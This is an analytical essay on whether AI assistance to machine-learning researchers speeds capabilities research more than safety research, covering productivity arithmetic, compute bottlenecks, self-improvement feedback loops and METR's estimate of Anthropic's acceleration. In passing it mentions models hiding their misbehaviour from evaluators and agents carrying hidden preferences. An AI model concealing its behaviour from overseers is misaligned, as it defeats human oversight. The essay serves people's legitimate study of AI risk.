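# AI assistance for capabilities researchers as a cause of faster and more reckless AI development

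## The worry and the premises it rests on

People who build AI systems now do much of their work with the help of other AI systems. A human researcher sets the direction and judges the results, while the system writes code, sets up experiments or sorts through their output. Anyone who pays can get this help, including researchers who make AI more powerful, some of whom are careless about safety. The worry is that this help brings dangerous systems before safety research can prepare for them. Others reply that safety researchers have the same tools and gain proportionally more from them.

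Suppose a company sells a coding assistant to every machine-learning researcher who wants one. A university safety team uses it to write tests that catch a model hiding what it is doing. A frontier laboratory, one of the companies that train the most capable models, uses it to make its training code run faster. A hobbyist with a few rented chips uses it to reproduce a training method from the laboratory's last paper. All three get more done in a week, and the company has trouble telling them apart because they ask the assistant similar questions, such as why a program ran out of memory. Whether selling the assistant does good or harm depends on the combined effect of what all three do with the time they save.

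*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 47% of software developers said they use AI tools daily. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models, that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025.

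### Capabilities, safety and compute

Capabilities research mainly makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Examples include a training method that makes a model better at mathematics and a change that halves the cost of running it. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to reveal when they do not. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it), oversight (checking what it does) and evaluation (testing what it can and will do).

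At a high level, the daily work of both kinds of researcher looks much the same. Chan, Padarath and colleagues divide AI research into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and both kinds of researcher do all four. A general-purpose assistant therefore helps both.

Both also need compute, meaning the chips, and the time on them, used to train and run AI systems and to do experiments. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among paying customers, capabilities research and safety research. At full speed, the model laboratory uses half its compute for capabilities research and 5 percent for safety, though these shares are assumptions, not measurements of any real company. Compute matters to the worry because a coding assistant doesn't give a laboratory more chips, so a researcher who writes experiments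 twice as fast may only start waiting for compute sooner.

### Why some people prefer assistants to agents

An autonomous research agent takes a task from a general instruction to a result with little or no human direction. Some people would choose an assistant even where an agent would be quicker, mostly to keep control. *Cyborgism*, an essay that proposes tools built around a human operator, argues that an agent brings its own preferences into the research and that nobody can identify them by inspecting its neural network. With the right kind of tool, it argues, only the human directs the research. The essay also objects to building agents, on the grounds that language models are poor at pursuing a goal over a long task and that fixing this weakness is capabilities research. This objection was stronger when ChatGPT was new, because the laboratories have since done much of that work themselves.

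Chan, Winter and colleagues also worry that people who take less part in research may lose the expertise they need to notice that something has gone wrong. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended research on their own.

AI assistance can still be harmful, because it can speed up development even under the seemingly safer arrangement in which humans control the research. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026. It found that human researchers were still in control and that much of the company's acceleration came from their use of models as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

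### The argument

Set out in steps, the worry runs as follows.

1. AI assistance makes machine-learning researchers faster.
2. Most of the researchers it helps do capabilities research, and some of them are reckless.
3. So dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.
4. Safety research does not speed up enough to compensate.
5. Withholding or redirecting the assistance would do better than supplying it.

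Premise 3 follows from the first two only if researchers' working time is a large part of what limits the pace of AI progress. If experiments are delayed mostly by a shortage of chips, faster coding brings the next model only slightly sooner.

Premise 4 depends on how much speed-up counts as "enough". If a dangerous capability is six years of work away at today's pace and the safety methods it calls for are eight years away, the safety gap, the time between the arrival of the danger and the readiness of the methods, is two years. If assistance doubles the pace of capabilities research, the danger arrives in three years. The safety methods must then be ready in five years to keep the gap at two, which takes a speed-up of 8/5, or 1.6. If safety research goes only 1.3 times as fast, the methods take a little over six years and the gap grows to about three. These figures are invented, but whenever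 safety research starts out behind, it can speed up somewhat less than capabilities research without the gap widening. The example also assumes that every part of the safety work speeds up equally, which is doubtful for any part that has to wait for a legislature to act.

Premise 5 is a claim about policy, and a person can accept the other four and still reject it. If one company withdraws its assistant, its customers may switch to another company's. Redirecting the help, for example by giving safety teams early access or free computing time, is a milder remedy than withholding it, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

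### Reckless and malicious developers

The worry is about reckless developers rather than malicious ones. A reckless developer does not intend harm, but takes risks with others' safety that a careful developer with the same knowledge would not take. *HIA and X-risk part 1* is an essay on human intelligence amplification (HIA) whose author expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first. It says in passing that even most leaders of capabilities research do not want that outcome.

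The distinction matters because the defences differ. A company can train its assistant to refuse requests for a weapon and close the account of a customer who keeps asking. Neither measure stops a reckless laboratory, because its requests are ordinary engineering questions. Better information, liability, regulation or less pressure from competitors might make it more careful. In racing models, where developers cut back on safety to get ahead, that pressure is the main cause of recklessness. A developer's size is also a poor guide to how reckless it is, since a hobbyist can be careful and a frontier laboratory reckless. The laboratory's carelessness will usually matter more.

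### Two cases on the line

Premise 2 divides researchers into two groups and premise 5 would have them treated differently, so both premises depend on a distinction that is not always easy to make.

To find signs of deception, a safety team might write an interpretability library, which is free software that displays which parts of a neural network respond to a given input. An engineer elsewhere might then discover that it also shows why a training run has stalled, and use it to save weeks of computing time. The definitions above do not neatly classify this library, because one goes by the effect of the work and the other by its aim. If people mostly use the library for its intended purpose, it is safety research with a spillover, a benefit to work it was not made for. If nine in ten users are debugging training runs, it is capabilities research too, whatever its makers intended.

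There are precedents. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post that warns against "safety-relevant" capabilities work, gives as the standard example reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers meant it to bring models into line with what people want, and it made them more capable in general. The post's other example is the instruction "let's think step by step", a harmless-looking way to get more careful answers that helped lead to reasoning models. The post doesn't estimate how much either one sped up development, and companies with products to sell had good reason to look for such methods anyway.

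A capability evaluation raises a different problem, because developers can use it to train models. Suppose a safety group writes two hundred research tasks with automatic scoring, so that governments can see when a model is close to doing AI research by itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies run evaluations of this general kind. But according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on fast feedback that a computer can check. The model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Developers could train a model on the two hundred tasks in the same way. Keeping the tasks secret would prevent this, but a public ranking would still give developers a score to try to improve.

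The line between safety and capabilities research is clearer here than it is for the library, because writing the test is safety research and different people do the capabilities research of training against it. But this case is a problem for premise 5. Even if a company sold its assistant only to safety researchers, capabilities researchers would still gain from whatever those customers published.

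One solution is to judge people by their purpose. *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* asks those who push the frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake" to stop, but exempts advances that are a regretted side effect of alignment research. Researchers can workably judge their own conduct by this standard, but it is less useful for predicting when a dangerous system will arrive, because the date depends on the effects of research, whatever its purpose.

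### Who holds the worry and who disputes it

The worry rests on an idea older than coding assistants, which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called differential intellectual progress. The Alignment Forum's entry *Differential intellectual progress* explains that safe advanced AI needs both the means to build it and a theory of how to make it safe, while unsafe AI needs only the means. General advances therefore raise the risk unless safety work keeps up. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that, for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI above 10 percent, speeding up public progress is "obviously bad" and needs a far higher standard of evidence than people usually ask for. Even *Cyborgism*, which argues for building research tools, concedes that capabilities researchers might pick up the same tools, and calls this the "weakest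 link" in its case.

By late 2026 a version of the worry had reached the laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with most of its most informative evidence redacted, because Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give others a roadmap and make the risks worse. He also said that the material was commercially sensitive, so it is hard to know how much the safety reason influenced the decision. Anthropic meanwhile sells Claude Code, a coding assistant, to developers generally.

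Few people now deny premise 1 outright. They disagree about how large the effect is and whether it leads to premise 3. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) called the evidence on AI-assisted research mixed, noting that real projects have ambiguous goals and that it takes a long time to learn whether an improvement to a training method worked. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, which weakens that doubt for one company.

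Premise 4 draws the most direct denials. *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that good outcomes are narrow targets and take more new ideas to reach than bad ones, so extra brainpower favours good outcomes. *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects the opposing reasons, not all of which the author believes. One is that persuading the public and passing laws take legwork and time, which cleverer researchers can do little to reduce. Both essays are about smarter humans, and the hopeful argument applies poorly to a tool whose main strength is code. An Anthropic employee, writing for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, replies more directly. He accepts that safety takes time but expects automated alignment research to help a lot.

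Chan, Padarath and colleagues suspect the opposite, because safety is harder to measure than capability and a model may hide its misbehaviour. They also say it is unclear whether safety teams gain more or less from AI than other teams do. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. For now, both sides of the debate over premise 4 argue largely from the nature of safety and capabilities work.

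Some critics go further and doubt that faster capabilities research is bad for safety at all. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* points out that a developer who only wants accurate answers must still stop the model from bluffing, which is a small alignment problem. The usual objection to premise 5 is that others would do the same work shortly afterwards, so holding back gains little. Conjecture rejects this argument because it doesn't meet the company's standard of evidence. The strength of the objection depends on how long the delay would be and whether safety researchers could use that time.

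## From faster tasks to faster AI progress

The step from faster researchers (premise 1) to earlier dangerous capabilities (premise 3) involves three speed-ups. A task speed-up is how many times faster one job, such as writing a script to load data, goes with AI. An output speed-up is the factor by which a researcher's monthly output increases. A progress speed-up is how many times faster AI systems improve. People easily mistake a task speed-up for a progress speed-up, which is usually much smaller.

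### From a task to a researcher's output

Suppose an engineer spends five hours of a ten-hour day writing code and the other five reading, talking to colleagues, deciding what to try and looking at the results of finished runs. If an assistant makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes half an hour and the other work still takes five hours, so ten hours' work fits into five and a half. The task speed-up is 10, but the output speed-up is 10/5.5, or about 1.82.

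The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share f of the work goes k times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/k).

Once k is large, increasing it further barely raises the engineer's output. An assistant that wrote her code instantly would only double her output, because the other half of her day would be as long as before. To more than double it, the assistant has to help with more of her work.

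It is therefore important to know how AI researchers spend their time. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight of them, and all eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. This work remained central even for senior people who also planned and managed. Forming hypotheses and planning research seemed to take relatively little time, though most of the researchers stressed their importance. Owen also showed them sample tasks, such as replacing one component of a model with another and retraining it, and asked what would happen if AI could do such tasks alone. One researcher said it would automate 60 percent of their time. Another said it would save hours or days in a project of several months. Six of the eight doubted that AI would be this capable in the near future. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, so that doubt has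 proved less accurate than their descriptions of how they spend their time.

AI assistance changes the mix of work researchers do, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for. A researcher who can set up an experiment in ten minutes will try ideas that weren't worth a day's coding before, and some of them will work. The calculation should also include the time she spends checking what the assistant wrote, which is easy to leave out.

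### From output to AI progress

If everyone at a laboratory gets 1.82 times as much done, the laboratory's algorithms will probably improve less than 1.82 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for compute and they duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research mathematically, includes a "stepping-on-toes" parameter for this duplication, so that doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

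A simple way to allow for both effects is to raise labour to a power below one. If the exponent is 0.4 and compute is fixed, 1.82 times the labour makes algorithms improve about 1.27 times as fast (1.82^0.4). "Algorithms" here means everything except compute, including training methods, data, fine-tuning and the tools that developers build around a model.

Models also improve because laboratories train them on more chips. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, guessed in a 2023 talk at Anthropic that algorithms in this broad sense had accounted for about half of the previous five years' progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes the same split. If progress from algorithms becomes 1.27 times as fast and progress from compute continues at the same pace, overall AI progress becomes 0.5 × 1.27 + 0.5, or about 1.14, times as fast.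 The tenfold task speed-up therefore speeds up AI progress by about 14 percent, so a capability that was three years away would arrive a little over four months early.

The exponent and the shares are illustrative, and nobody has measured them well. The table changes one of them at a time.

| What changes | Researcher's output | Progress in algorithms | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 1.82 | 1.27 | 1.14 |
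| The assistant writes code instantly | 2.00 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| The assistant speeds up 80% of the work tenfold | 3.57 | 1.66 | 1.33 |
| The exponent on labour is 0.2 | 1.82 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| The exponent on labour is 0.6 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| Algorithms supply 70% of AI progress | 1.82 | 1.27 | 1.19 |

An exponent of 0.4 may be somewhat high. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that about two thirds of a laboratory's research money is spent on compute. In a standard economic model with competitive markets, labour's exponent equals its share of the spending, so it would be about one third before allowing for duplicated work. But these numbers may be too low for the most advanced laboratories. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have lately improved 1.9 times as fast, which would require researchers' output to rise about thirteenfold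 unless something else, such as extra chips, contributed.

The 1.27 figure also describes the pace just after the assistant arrives. As researchers use up the easier improvements, each further one takes more effort. If the assistant gets no better, the pace gradually falls back towards what it would have been without the assistant, and the laboratory stays ahead of its old schedule.

### Can labour replace compute?

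A constant exponent implies that extra labour always helps, though by less and less. Some economists think this is too pessimistic, while others think it's too optimistic because a laboratory with a fixed number of chips will eventually have nothing useful for more researchers to do.

The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, written σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips caps the pace of research however much labour the laboratory adds. The constant exponent is the borderline case, where σ is exactly 1.

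In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that labour and compute are probably complements. Among the software fields they consider, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that the progress depends on the compute. As a rough guide to σ, they use an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With a value that low, a burst of progress from software alone would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also note that programmers have been automating their own work for years, with software libraries and more recently with language models, without an explosion of research. They admit that all of this evidence is weak.

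Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek up to 2024, covering 27 company-years. They examined how each company's research compute per employee changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. It rose enough to give an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

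They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. An experiment close in size to the largest models gets more expensive as those models grow, even when chips get cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

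It isn't obvious which version is right, and the data are thin. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every company had always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless their sources define research and training differently. Whitfill and Wu are two of the later paper's nine authors, and that paper calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

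In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note, Davidson replied to the manufacturing comparison. If labour and compute matter equally and σ is about 0.7, fixed compute caps software progress at about six times today's pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Davidson finds that cap implausibly low. He says that economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, and that they count workers without allowing for smarter ones.

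I think his most useful argument concerns experiments.

When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. The number of experiments near the size of the largest models that the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Davidson sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed as a result, which counts against the objection that only experiments of that size matter. This is a good reason to doubt that σ is near zero.

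*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives some support to the sceptics. It found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate. If so, small experiments can't fully replace big ones. But developers can often improve prompting, fine-tuning and the tools around a finished model without large experiments, as Davidson's 2023 talk mentions. Some of these improvements raise performance in a particular area more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

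Researchers who do this work also expect compute to matter a lot. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine each member of staff replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The company would have 900 times the labour, while its compute grew at the usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were.

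Most of the five people interviewed said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. For small experiments, though, the main constraint is usually the time it takes to write the code, so a coding assistant should help most there. How useful that help is depends on whether the results carry over to larger models. As an example of a result that might not, one researcher cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. The sample is small and possibly biased because the interviewees were found through professional contacts, and the interviews date from March 2024.

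The exact value of σ matters less for human-led assistance than this debate might suggest. In the example above, lowering σ from 1 to 0.7, with labour's initial weight still at 0.4, reduces the speed-up in algorithms from 1.27 to 1.25. With 900 times the labour, the same change reduces it from about 15 to about 3. The compute bottleneck is therefore mainly an objection to forecasts about fully automated research. It undermines premise 3 only if σ is close to zero or labour's initial weight is small. The bottleneck may reduce the speed-up less for safety research, to the extent that such research needs less compute.

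### When better models speed up their own improvement

Capabilities researchers use AI assistants to develop the next assistants, which then speed up later research. Many leading AI researchers expect AI to have a greater impact than any previous technological revolution. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) traces this belief to the idea of such a feedback loop.

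A feedback loop doesn't have to produce runaway growth. Davidson's talk gives the example of an AI researcher that writes three papers in three months and learns from them how to run twice as many copies of itself on the same chips. The next doubling takes more papers. If it takes four, the two copies finish in two months, and progress accelerates even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress slows. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

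The evidence is mixed on which side of this line AI falls. Ho and Whitfill estimate how much software efficiency rises when research effort doubles. When they measure effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are all on the compounding side, with very wide uncertainty. But if compute makes up two thirds of research input and does not grow, the estimates shrink by a factor of three, which puts them all on the fading side.

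Davidson's imaginary AI does all the research itself. With human-led assistance, a better model first has to make researchers more productive, and much of the gain disappears on the way, as in the chain above. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that covers this case too. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs, such as staff and chips, stopped growing. It would if

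(return to research) × (effect of better models on research) × (effect of better algorithms on models) > 1.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve for each 1 percent of extra research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of better algorithms on models at 6.5, which they derive from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They have almost no direct evidence about the effect of better models on research, so they calculate how large it would have to be, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

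The paper then compares this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding assistant in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

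Even 9 percent is probably too high. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also measures staff output, and research depends on compute as well. With the exponent of 0.4 from the earlier example, fourfold output per researcher would multiply overall research effort by only about 1.7, or 3.5 percent per point.

But the 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI went from doubtfully useful to part of most engineers' work, so the effect of the latest models could be well above it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

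A feedback loop that fades can still make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. At 9 percent per point, the paper's model implies that a one-time increase in research effort eventually improves algorithms a little more than twice as much as it would without the loop. At 3.5 percent, it improves them about 1.3 times as much. Premise 3 therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, though one would make the problem much worse.

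The calibration also leaves out the revenue loop, in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to train better models. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and find that growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere are enough to cause this within six years. Complete automation is a much stronger assumption than assistance, but the revenue loop already works with assistants because laboratories sell them.

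There are reasons to expect any acceleration to stall. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that as a laboratory adds compute and agents, waste and repetition will increase, and progress will be closer to linear than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a growth spurt could end. Suppose AI is good at improving the low-level code that runs on chips, and this code currently achieves half of its possible efficiency. AI can then at most double the code's speed. After that, the other parts of training will limit overall progress unless AI gets better at improving them too.

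Better data from the laboratories would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but acknowledge these would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

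## How much AI assistance has sped up frontier laboratories

Most measurements of how much AI helps its developers cover single tasks or a researcher's output. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is more useful for testing the worry that AI assistance speeds up AI development, because it uses the laboratory's internal data to estimate how much AI has sped up progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

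METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied company records, including benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff surveys. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

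METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For models that Anthropic never released, METR had the date when most employees could start using them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had given a speed-up of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document describing that model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, with public models alone one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

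The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because it covers the error in each model's score but not METR's choice of models or assumptions about the index. One assumption concerns how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. The harder the hardest tasks are relative to the rest, the more a model has improved when it starts to solve them. Under different assumptions the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

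*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers only tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result, and it may not apply to work such as choosing a research direction. This limitation is only partly reassuring, because some dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, are also easy to check.

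uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment, includes METR's list of ways it could be wrong. The speed-up may be too high because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

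METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and much of AI progress depends on adding compute. This makes the result more significant. Thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

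The interviews show why AI's share of the speed-up is hard to estimate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, according to Brinsa.

Since the staff use AI mainly as an assistant, the acceleration is evidence about the human-led arrangement that the worry concerns.

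METR had more evidence than it could publish. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted evidence including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. With that evidence, outsiders could check whether faster research had led to better algorithms or whether something else had raised the benchmark scores. For now, they have to trust METR's judgment. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

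Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he accepted that AI speeds up the company's research but said the size of the effect is hard to determine precisely.

### What Anthropic had said before

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. It had become less confident of this because its best models were starting to get nearly full marks on its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026).

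Anthropic also showed METR a private version of that report, which was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

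The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more but did not claim a doubling, according to thezvi. That is compatible with METR's later estimate because METR's range is wide.

Anthropic and METR also use different baselines. Anthropic's August statement compares the company's pace with what it would be without AI. METR compares that pace with an earlier period when staff already used some AI, so its method leaves out any speedup AI was providing then.

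Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared, and investors may like to hear that its research is getting faster. But its safety commitments give it a reason to report a smaller speed-up. An outside estimate is therefore valuable, even with much of its evidence missing.

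### The R&D Automation Index

On 17 September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how Claude and Anthropic's staff divide the company's AI research and development work. The index doesn't measure any of the three speed-ups. The post calls for other laboratories to publish similar figures.

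The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude was at or above "collaborates" for more than 90 percent of the work, including that 26 percent. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any category Anthropic measured.

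Anthropic produced the figures itself from Slack messages and other work records, using its own models to rate the work. It acknowledges that such ratings have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model might overrate Claude's part in a project if the records describe Claude's work in detail but omit the conversation in which researchers decided what to try. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the exact level is less certain.

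Turning the index into an output speed-up takes further assumptions. One is that the percentages are shares of the time the work would take people without AI. If supervising Claude takes a tenth as long as doing the work, and collaborating with it halves the time, a hundred hours of work takes 2.6 hours for the part Claude leads, 32 for the part where it collaborates and 10 for the rest, or about 45 hours in all. Output then rises 2.2-fold. If collaboration saves only a fifth of the time, output rises about 1.6-fold. Most of the gain depends on the collaborative work, although the 26 percent that Claude leads made the headlines.

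### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

This claim is about which tasks AI can do, not how much it speeds up research. A system that finishes a three-day task overnight saves nearly three days if the result is right, and much less if a researcher has to find out why it is wrong. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

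According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. METR has estimated how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, but no outside group has published a comparable estimate for OpenAI.

### What staff say about their own productivity

The largest estimates are self-reported. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The polls measure how much staff think their output has sped up, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

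The twelvefold figure is also hard to reconcile with the R&D Automation Index. If somewhat less than a tenth of the work was below the "collaborates" level and took as long as before, Amdahl's law would limit the gain in output to a little over tenfold, even if everything else took no time. Claude may have improved between August and October, and it also gives some help below that level. But more likely, people were thinking of the tasks where Claude helps most, or counting work they would never have done without it.

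The fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used came from an earlier survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for such a figure to be right, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour. The speed-up would have to apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thinks Anthropic's models are very unlikely to be this useful.

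In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could fully automate the work, and the worry about assistants depends on this possibility.

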